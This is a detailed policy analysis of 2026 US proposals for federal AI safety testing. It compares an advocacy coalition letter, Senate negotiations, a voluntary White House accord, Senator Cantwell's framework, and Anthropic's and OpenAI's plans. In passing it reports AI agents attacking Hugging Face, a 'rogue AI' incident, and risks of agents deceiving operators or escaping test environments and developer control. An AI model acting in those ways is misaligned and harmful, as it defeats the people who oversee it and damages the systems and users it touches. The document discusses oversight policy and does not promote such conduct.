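The coalition wrote to Majority Leader John Thune and Democratic leader Chuck Schumer because the Senate was already working on a bill. Thune was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Five days before the letter, CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reported that the bill would create a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Reuters added that the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps and send government auditors to test its products. The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons.

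The signatories described three requirements as the minimum for any federal law:

- The government, not AI companies, sets "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards.
- Independent evaluators examine advanced models and the way companies develop them, and companies cannot opt out.
- Federal law sets a floor, and states remain free to add stricter rules.

#### Standards

A duty of care differs from a government standard in who decides what is safe enough. Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Under a duty of care, the developer could choose its own tests and safeguards and defend them as reasonable if the Commerce Secretary challenged them. Under a government standard, it would know in advance which tests to run and what results it needed. A duty of care adapts more easily to new technology, but nobody had yet settled what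 "reasonable" would mean in the Senate bill.

The signatories were clear about who should write the standards but not about what the standards should contain. The letter doesn't mention CAISI, NIST or any bill. It also doesn't define "advanced AI", propose a penalty or ask for money. A coalition of 20 groups might have struggled to agree on those details.

A month before the letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a policy blueprint that proposes government examiners and binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework. The standards would draw on the best industry practice, government analysis and independent expertise. Companies would therefore influence the rules under ARI's plan, although the letter states that they "cannot be trusted with setting the rules". The two positions are compatible if companies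 advise and the government decides. But a government with little expertise could end up adopting most of what the companies recommend.

#### Evaluation

The letter asks for evaluation of "AI development" as well as finished models, which is broader than testing models before release. Such evaluation would therefore cover internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

The signatories did not specify whether government staff or private auditors should do the work, so either the licensed auditors in Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act or the government auditors discussed in the Senate talks might satisfy them. They also did not ask for a power to block a model that failed, whereas Thune's group of Senate negotiators was discussing how the government could stop an unsafe release.

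#### State laws

The coalition disagreed most directly with the Senate negotiators over state laws. The signatories warned Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". California had enacted a new example on 9 September, the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products. A federal ban on state AI laws could make such a law unenforceable, depending on how the ban is worded.

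Some signatories were more flexible than the letter suggests. The policy principles that Americans for Responsible Innovation published separately accept narrow preemption if the federal framework is strong enough. Under them, Congress could displace state rules on a specific task it had taken over, such as testing models for catastrophic risks. Public Knowledge had called the FRONTIER Act the best proposal so far, even though the bill would stop states from requiring their own audits. These two groups would probably accept a trade, so a senator could reasonably treat the request for a floor as an opening position. Other signatories, such as Demand Progress Action and the Tech Oversight Project, might be less willing to compromise.

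### A coalition without companies

Forty-five of the 66 signatories of the October 2024 letter were companies, investors or trade associations. None of them signed the September 2026 letter, and neither did any university. Only five organizations signed both letters: ARI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, FAR.AI and Public Knowledge. The Future of Life Institute, which had signed the July 2024 letter but not the October one, also signed the 2026 letter.

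Companies account for most of the change in signatories, but about 12 of the roughly 17 nonprofits, research groups and professional societies that signed in October 2024 did not sign the September 2026 letter. Some may have preferred voluntary standards, and the organizers may not have approached others.

The coalition also gained new kinds of members. Consumer Reports joined, as did Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of media, and Common Cause and Issue One, which campaign for government reform. The conservative Institute for Family Studies signed alongside Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI and a member of the institute's staff had signed the Humans First letter in May, so the September letter brought part of that conservative campaign together with groups that had fought federal preemption in June.

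Three of the five individuals who signed came from AI safety organizations or research: Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Alexander Turner. The other two were Girish Sastry of Guidelight and Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly. New York's RAISE Act is one of the laws a federal ceiling would override.

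#### What the absence of companies made possible

In 2024 the coalition asked for "pre-deployment testing" without asking Congress to require it. Asking for a requirement would probably have driven away many of its corporate members. In 2026 the signatories could ask for compulsory rules and accuse the leading companies of having "broken the public trust time and again", an accusation no AI developer would have signed.

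Having no company signatories also protected the letter from the charge of regulatory capture that Cruz had made in 2024. Hawley had similar suspicions and would have been harder to persuade with a letter that OpenAI had signed. At a hearing on 30 September, he criticized AI executives for supporting measures that he thought would exempt them from antitrust law and let them help write the regulations. "No to them writing the regulations", he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*.

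#### What it cost

Unlike an advocacy group's signature, a company's suggests to senators that the company believes it can comply with the bill and will not spend heavily to defeat it. In 2024, the chipmakers and defence contractors on the list also showed Republicans that ordinary businesses supported testing. The 2026 coalition could offer neither assurance to the Republican-majority Senate.

The loss seems larger because at least one developer agreed with part of the request. OpenAI announced on 9 September that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that a top executive had endorsed a plan for mandatory outside reviews, apparently the FRONTIER Act. A letter that asked only for mandatory independent audits might have attracted OpenAI, but it would have had to omit the attack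 on the companies and probably the floor for state laws, which several of the advocacy groups cared about most.

### Other pressure on Congress

Ten House members released their own letter the same day. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, led the effort, joined by six other Democrats and three Republicans. They asked Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* quotes their view that Congress "cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting".

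The members pointed to dozens of bipartisan bills that committees had already approved, and did not insist on any particular one. That helped Obernolte and Ted Lieu sign together, three months after Lieu had rejected Obernolte's draft over its treatment of state laws. It also meant Johnson could not satisfy the group by scheduling a vote on one bill. He cancelled the votes planned for the next day, and the House left early for a recess that lasted until after the election.

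Hawley and Blumenthal asked for a vote on their bill to require evaluations by the Energy Department. In a letter to congressional leaders that Solender reported on 15 September, they wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" and that attacks by groups of AI agents had removed any doubt about the danger. Congress did not vote on the bill before the election.

On the day of the ARI letter, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI systems. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reported that Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected because the requirement might apply to search engines and software that doctors use for prescriptions. Paul wanted a bipartisan committee to study the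 risks first, but Kennedy rejected that as another delay.

Paul's objection would also apply to the ARI letter, which leaves "advanced AI" undefined. The bills in Congress mostly avoid the problem by setting thresholds for computing power or company size. If a coalition leaves the definition to lawmakers, opponents can assume the broadest one.

Little time remained for any of these efforts. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged the window to act before the midterms "essentially shut". Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that by 29 September the talks among Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had stalled, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election. A Republican objection then blocked an AI safety bill from Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat,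 according to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with six of them: Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

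Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
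4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" later (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The accord and the ARI letter are closest on outside evaluation. The accord also covers training, so it addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in better than a test just before release would. Backing outside evaluation was a real change for the Trump administration. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* explains that officials had distrusted many outside evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses careful calculation to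 try to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called such assessments "pseudoscience".

The accord is the opposite of what the coalition wanted on who sets the rules. Scribner, Mills and Curi's *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (2026) reported that Trump told reporters the companies are "going to be policing each other". He called the commitment "morally binding" and planned to appoint about ten people to oversee it. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted that the accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Krishnan's *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (2026) reported that Blumenthal objected at the next day's hearing that companies could simply stop being "morally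 bound".

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made the best case for the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. Cato argues that public promises may be enforceable because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish a company that breaks them. It adds that companies could change their methods as the technology changes and hire auditors without waiting for the government to license them.

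The FTC could probably act against a company that advertised an outside audit and never had one. A company that hired a lenient auditor would be much harder to catch, because the accord sets no standard for judging the audit. A company could also publicly withdraw its promise without deceiving anyone. The ARI letter predates the accord by two weeks, but its complaint that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" fits the accord well.

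There is little sign that the coalition brought about the accord. Eastland describes it as an attempt to avoid new government rules five weeks before an election in which, according to a Quinnipiac poll, more than seven in ten voters preferred candidates who backed stricter limits on AI. If anything, the accord gave Republican leaders a reason to wait, because they could point to audits that companies had already promised.

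### Cantwell's framework

Cantwell, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles for AI legislation on 7 October. Earlier that year, she had sponsored the Future of AI Innovation Act with Todd Young, which would keep testing voluntary. Now she wanted NIST to write enforceable safety standards for AI systems that could cause catastrophic harm, including systems that might escape human control or break out of a test environment.

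The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) states that developers should not release covered models until an independent audit confirms that the models meet the standards. Government staff and outside experts would both conduct ongoing testing. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, developers would have to give testers and auditors the access they need to assess risks and investigate serious incidents. Developers would also have to report dangerous cyber capabilities, failed safeguards and loss of control over AI agents.

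A committee aide told Roll Call that government experts could test whether a model helps design a biological or nuclear weapon, which takes national security expertise. The aide said private testers might be better at finding out whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) also reported that Cantwell had not decided how to enforce the rules, though the aide mentioned civil and criminal penalties.

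The testing provisions match the coalition's request and in places exceed it. The signatories wanted compulsory, independent evaluation but did not ask Congress to make release depend on the result. Cantwell apparently does, although Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* points out that she makes the audit a condition of release in her introduction but not in the section on auditing. Even without that condition, a mandatory audit would give the coalition what it asked for.

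Her plan is less certain to cover models before release. Continuous testing could begin during development, and she wants standards for development as well as deployment. But the audit applies to release, and a company might use a powerful model internally for months before then. The bill would have to specify when testers first get access.

Cantwell also agrees with the coalition on standards and names NIST, which the letter leaves out. Cato hopes that relying on NIST would keep the rules flexible, because its standards are usually voluntary, but that is hard to reconcile with Cantwell's word "enforceable". Moving away from voluntary standards may also lead companies to share less with NIST, because its standards could then keep their products off the market.

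Cantwell did not adopt the coalition's position on state laws. Cato criticizes her silence because it fears that states will add their own requirements, while the signatories had reason to be disappointed that she had not promised to protect those requirements.

| | Safety standards | Evaluation | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARI letter | Binding, set by the government | Compulsory and independent | States may be stricter |
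| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks in mid-September | A duty to take reasonable precautions | Government auditors could test products | Some would become unenforceable |
| White House accord | Each company's own controls | External auditor, voluntary | Unaffected |
| Cantwell's framework | Enforceable, set by NIST | Continuous government and outside testing, with independent audits | No position |

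The resemblance does not show that the letter persuaded Cantwell. She had already argued at a hearing on telecommunications networks that federal agencies must lead testing of frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing*. The summer's incidents could have led both her and the coalition to similar positions. She was also planning for a possible return as committee chair. She had no part in negotiating Thune's bill, although Reuters' sources said she had weighed in on it.

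The election gave Democrats the Senate, which makes her framework more important than it was in October, but it still needs bill text and Republican votes. Cruz told reporters that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state laws. In early December lawmakers had not agreed on whether to override those laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute told the AP that new state laws are pressuring Congress to act. If she is right, the coalition has a practical reason to hold out for the floor, because relief from state laws is the main thing it could offer companies in return for compulsory testing.

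## AI company staff and executives as advocates of federal testing

No AI company signed the September letter to Senate leaders, but AI company executives and employees made their own requests. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees asked the US government to help prepare for a possible slowdown in AI development. Anthropic proposed mandatory outside evaluation in June and showed lawmakers a draft bill in October. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in September.

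David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of seeking rules that only large companies can afford. Anthropic's thresholds largely address that concern for small companies, but less so for mid-sized rivals. Some clauses in the draft bill would also protect Anthropic itself from the government.

### The employees' letter

The statement, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, all from companies that build frontier models. Most of the attention went to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, but employees of younger companies such as Thinking Machines signed too. Senior leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

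According to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, the signatories asked in a single sentence for the government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning research that AI systems do on their own successors. They did not call for a pause, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) point out in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, but wanted governments to have the option of one.

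This is only indirectly connected to federal testing. The signatories addressed the government in general and did not ask Congress for a law or propose that anyone examine models before release. But countries or companies that agree to slow down need evaluators to check that the others have done so, and evaluators are also needed to measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, later turned the letter into a list of recommendations. One is that countries with national AI institutes should work together on verification, which would presumably involve CAISI. Another is addressed to Congress, but it is about ensuring that companies can build data centres in the United States.

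OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, it said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future" and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the letter, since nothing in it would have changed what the company did that year. The letter is better evidence of staff opinion, since staff publicly agreed with employees of competing companies while the Trump administration took the opposite view.

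### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic had made a much more specific request seven weeks earlier, when Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified outsiders and compared them to the inspections that aircraft must pass. Until then the company had mostly supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains that he no longer thought transparency was enough after Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security.

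The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay would cover a developer only if it met two conditions:

- it develops models that take more than 10^25 operations to train
- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

The computing threshold is a tenth of the usual 10^26, so the financial condition would do most of the work of excluding smaller companies.

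Covered developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and tell a government agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days.

Each developer would also have to hire an independent evaluator within six months of enactment. The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report, access to the company's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the company's main conclusions. The company generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

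Anthropic concedes that companies may look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, and that evaluators could be paid from a common fund. It also thinks a government agency should ideally be able to do all of the evaluation itself, and might eventually replace private evaluators.

Anthropic's framework is less definite about how to stop a dangerous model, offering several options instead of a single recommendation. An agency might act if a company skipped an evaluation, chose an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little time, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe. The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models. To prevent the agency from abusing its power, lawmakers could forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk, or require it to go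 to court for every remedy.

### The draft bill

By October, Anthropic's representatives were showing members of Congress a bill. *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (CNA, 16 October) reported that Politico had learned of the bill from three people, and that Anthropic had confirmed it was based on the June framework.

Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

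To stop the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend it. The judge could do so only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

Suppose an evaluator finishes testing an unreleased model on a Monday. The table shows how the blocking test would apply to four possible findings.

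| Finding | Could a judge suspend the model? |
|---|---|
| It can coach a novice through making a contagious pathogen, its safeguards are easy to get around, and release is a week away | Probably yes |
| Criminals could use it to steal about $300 million from small businesses, with no injuries | No, because the damage is too small |
| It gives a chemist effective help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds of people | No, because chemical weapons are not among the three causes |
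| It could help build a successor that escapes human control in a year or two | Probably not, because the risk is not imminent |

The third finding is the hardest to defend because government testers already look for chemical weapons risks, and Obernolte and Trahan's June draft counted them as catastrophic. The last finding matters because the bill's list of causes omits automated research, which was one of the four risks in Anthropic's framework.

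Even in the pathogen case, the model could be public before the department heard anything. The evaluator has until Thursday to report, and the company could move the release forward to Wednesday. The bill is meant for companies that would not wait for the report voluntarily.

Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading developers have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. An existing model could still have failed the test, because the test concerns what a model might do. In September Amodei wrote that agents like those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage within 6 to 12 months. A judge who accepted his forecast might still doubt that a danger 6 months away was imminent.

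Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other leading developers had done, but he considered it "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act. It is clearly weaker on emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue a provisional order immediately and hold the hearing afterwards. Anthropic's own framework had suggested temporary remedies or fast-tracked lawsuits for imminent risks, but accounts of the draft describe only a request to a judge.

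The clause looks like part of a longer dispute over how much power the department should have. In July, disagreements with Anthropic held up the bill that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating, according to Newsquawk, a financial news service that cited Punchbowl. The dispute was over whether to rely on risk disclosure or give the department continuing power to halt models. The October draft lets the department seek to halt a model but leaves the decision to a court.

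According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the draft would also override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic had supported several laws with such rules, and Lau and colleagues report that it was the first major developer to endorse the Illinois law. In June it had accepted preemption only if Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. It's doubtful that the draft meets that condition, since the framework would have let an agency act against a company that evaded its evaluation, even without proof of an imminent catastrophe.

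### Amodei's call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI was advancing too fast for safety research to keep up, partly because AI was helping to build its own successors. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, so that they could check how a model was trained as well as the finished product. Anthropic committed to this immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require it of other AI companies.

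Three other company heads supported Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit embedded evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the general direction, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column.

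Only Altman made a specific promise, and it was voluntary. None of these statements, as reported, endorsed a particular law. Amodei thought regulation was the most effective way to slow the industry because it would also reach companies that did not want to cooperate. But he expected legislation to be slow, and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him suggesting that companies set standards together in the meantime. The voluntary accord at the White House came two weeks later.

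### The November principles

On 30 November Amodei said a law should require companies to assess the risks of a frontier model when they begin training it, when they begin using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the model, and embedded evaluators would monitor the company's safety work. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Amodei thought voluntary rules were not enough because a single company that did not follow them could endanger everyone, even if the others were careful.

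He also proposed a waiting period of roughly 60 to 90 days, which the regulator could extend, before a much more capable model could help improve the next generation. His last principle was that safety standards should rise with a model's capabilities. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the authorities could stop the training or release of a model that did not meet the standard for its level.

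These principles are stricter than the bill Anthropic had circulated six weeks before.

| | June framework | October draft bill | November principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates | An independent evaluator, perhaps the government later | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | Government agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators |
| Grounds for blocking a model | A missing or poor evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, from three causes | An unacceptable risk to the public, or failure to meet the safety standard for the model's capabilities |
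| Who decides | An agency, or a court at its request | A federal judge | The government, through a defined administrative process |
| State laws | Overridden only where a strong federal law does the same job | Overridden on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports | Free to be stricter in most areas |

After the election, Amodei wrote that federal law "should primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which is close to what opponents of preemption had wanted since June. He may have changed his mind, or the October draft, which preceded the election, may have been what Anthropic's lobbyists thought a Republican Congress would accept. The qualifiers "primarily" and "in most areas" leave room for exceptions, and he did not publish bill text showing how large they were.

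He also opposed giving companies that comply with the law any protection from lawsuits. If a model caused harm because its developer had been careless, the victims could sue even if the model had passed every test.

The proposal did not satisfy people who want AI development to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence. He answered that laws were better than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

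In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, supports the principles but doubts that the tests would have "teeth", since the leading developers already test their models and let outsiders do so. A company can also comply only on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety document to satisfy California's law and kept a separate one for its own decisions. This is a good reason to judge any version of the plan by what happens after a bad test result, which is where the October draft is weakest.

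### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI published its own blueprint in June, relying more on the government's testing office than Anthropic did. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to strengthen CAISI and make it the "premier institution" for evaluating frontier models and measuring how far AI has begun to improve itself. The blueprint also called for evaluations of severe risks and for transparency reports comparable across companies.

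The institute's main complaint was that OpenAI had listed the steps without making clear that they had to happen in order. CAISI needed staff and methods before it could run the evaluations, which mattered because the office had a small budget and frequent changes of director. Anthropic's plan avoids some of the problem because private evaluators would begin the work, but Anthropic admits that there are few of them too.

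On 9 September, OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in an essay by Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, who also endorsed four California bills. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, which is hostile to the campaign, quotes his view that the "policy window is open, for now". Supporting state bills alongside national rules fits OpenAI's strategy, which it calls "reverse federalism", of getting states to adopt similar laws that can serve as a common baseline. Anthropic's head of state relations told Politico that Anthropic looks for state laws that raise the standard. The two companies might therefore support the same bill in California but disagree about whether New York should go further.

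OpenAI's most ambitious request came on the same day as Amodei's November principles. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each company proving its safeguards before crossing the next limit. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, treated both proposals and a statement from Google DeepMind as a joint plea for limits. A congressional committee could turn most of Anthropic's framework into legislation in a few weeks, but it could not write OpenAI's limits into law without agreement on how to measure them.

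### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks has made the same accusation for more than a year. In October 2025, while still at the White House, he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In response, Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He is probably right, but a sincere executive can still propose rules that happen to help his company.

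In August 2026 Sacks criticised the idea of a regulator modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that it would delay models while China caught up, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He blamed Amodei and Hassabis for the idea, though the Trump administration was itself considering it in July. His objection has little force against Anthropic's framework or its draft bill, because neither would make a developer wait for permission, and a company could release a model between evaluations.

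His reply to the November principles was more careful. He wrote that testing and auditing are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but do not work for "the long tail of small custom models" that businesses make for their own use.

This worry has a historical precedent. According to Malone News, the big Chicago meatpackers supported federal inspection in 1906 because they had learned that it opened European markets to them. They fought only over who would pay for it, and they won, so taxpayers paid the inspectors. Smaller packers had to meet the same requirements.

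#### Small companies

The best reply to Sacks is that a business that adapts a model for its own use would have no duties under Anthropic's framework, because it falls below the thresholds: it does not spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The November principles are also meant for companies at or near the frontier. But an exemption carries a risk, because a small model can be dangerous too, especially if anyone can download it and remove its safeguards, so Anthropic can't fully answer both Sacks and the people who worry about such models.

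#### Mid-sized rivals

Sacks has a stronger case about companies just above the spending threshold. If the rules cost every covered developer $50 million a year, that would be 5% of the research budget of a company that spends $1 billion, but only 0.25% for one that spends $20 billion. A well-funded new company with hardly any customers could be covered because of its spending alone.

Anthropic's framework is stricter on smaller developers than the FRONTIER Act. The framework would require a developer with $600 million in revenue to get a full independent review of its risks, while the FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors only for companies with more than $5 billion. Anthropic could have copied the higher figure if it had wanted only to look responsible. Safety could explain the lower figure, since a company of that size can train a dangerous model, but the requirement would also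 burden Anthropic's competitors.

#### Open models

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic. Amodei rejects a general ban on them but wants compulsory tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The same test would be harder for an open model to pass because Anthropic's framework takes account of a model's active safeguards, which users can remove from a downloaded model.

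Small businesses could suffer indirectly. In July more than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that restrictions on open models would hurt firms that depend on cheap models. This is the most persuasive version of Sacks's point about the long tail. The firms would have no legal duties, but they might lose the models they build on. But the extra burden on open models follows from a real difference in risk, and exempting them would create a large loophole.

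#### Evaluators

The American Conservative also objects that the likely evaluators have ties to Anthropic. METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, has received funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years.

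The draft bill would apparently allow that $200 million-a-year contract as long as the fee did not depend on the findings. But an evaluator has a good reason to keep a client that size happy, and the client can decline to renew without giving a reason. The June framework's remedies, random assignment and a common fund, would address this problem much better, but neither appears in accounts of the October draft.

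#### The waiting period

A company in the lead has an obvious reason to want everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slower pace.

Amodei would apply the waiting period to models with "significantly greater capabilities", but he has not said which models they would be compared with, and that determines whether the period would preserve the lead. If a new model is compared with its developer's previous one, every company would wait after each big improvement, and the leader would stay ahead. Comparing it with the best model in the industry would make only the leader wait, so the others could catch up. The 14-day version that Anthropic is trying on itself uses the industry comparison, which works against Anthropic, so a law that kept that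 comparison would be hard to describe as regulatory capture.

#### Protection from the government

The clauses that would help Anthropic most concern the government rather than the costs to competitors that Sacks concentrates on. Under the October draft, no department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use unless the Commerce Department persuaded a judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* discusses this clause alongside the department's June export restrictions on Anthropic's models.

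The clause might not have prevented those restrictions. They applied only to foreign nationals, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company then disabled the models for all customers to ensure compliance. Government lawyers could argue that the restrictions limited exports and did not suspend anything. Still, Anthropic could have cited the statute, and the department would have had to explain why it had not gone to court.

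These protections would also cover OpenAI, Google and xAI, so they would not give Anthropic an advantage over its main rivals, but they would make all the large developers harder to restrain. A judge is a reasonable safeguard against an administration that punishes companies it dislikes, which Anthropic has some reason to fear. The override of state audit laws is harder to justify on those grounds. Amodei's November principles seem to abandon most of the override, but Anthropic has not published a revised bill with that change.

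## Federal testing, innovation and overlapping rules compared

The seven campaigns disagree most about whether testing should be compulsory and what should happen after a bad result. The table groups related bills and letters and uses the July text of the FRONTIER Act.

| Campaign | Who joined | Who would test | Compulsory? | After a bad result | Developers covered | State law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
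| 2024 letters to authorize the AI Safety Institute | 49, then 66 companies, associations, universities and nonprofits | The institute | No | No power to act | Volunteers | No change requested |
| Funding letters, 2024–2026 | About 100 organizations, then 24, then 26 | The existing office | No | No power to act | Volunteers | No change requested |
| 2026 bills to put CAISI into law | Trade groups, think tanks and some safety groups | CAISI, with the Energy Department in the Senate bill | No | House bill: the director may inform the National Security Council | Volunteers | House bill: states may not regulate a company with information it supplied |
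| FRONTIER Act | Sponsors from both parties, with praise from nine organizations | Private auditors, licensed for the largest developers | Yes | Recommended corrections, or an emergency order if danger is imminent | Above 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Ceiling on disclosure, audits and incident reports; Trahan now proposes a floor |
| Government testing before release | Conservative activists, church leaders and sponsors from both parties | Energy Department or NSA | Yes | A report in one bill, binding recommendations in the other | Above 10^26 operations, or as Commerce decides | Not a central issue |
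| September 2026 letter | 20 advocacy groups and five individuals | Independent evaluators | Yes | Not specified | "Advanced AI", undefined | Floor |
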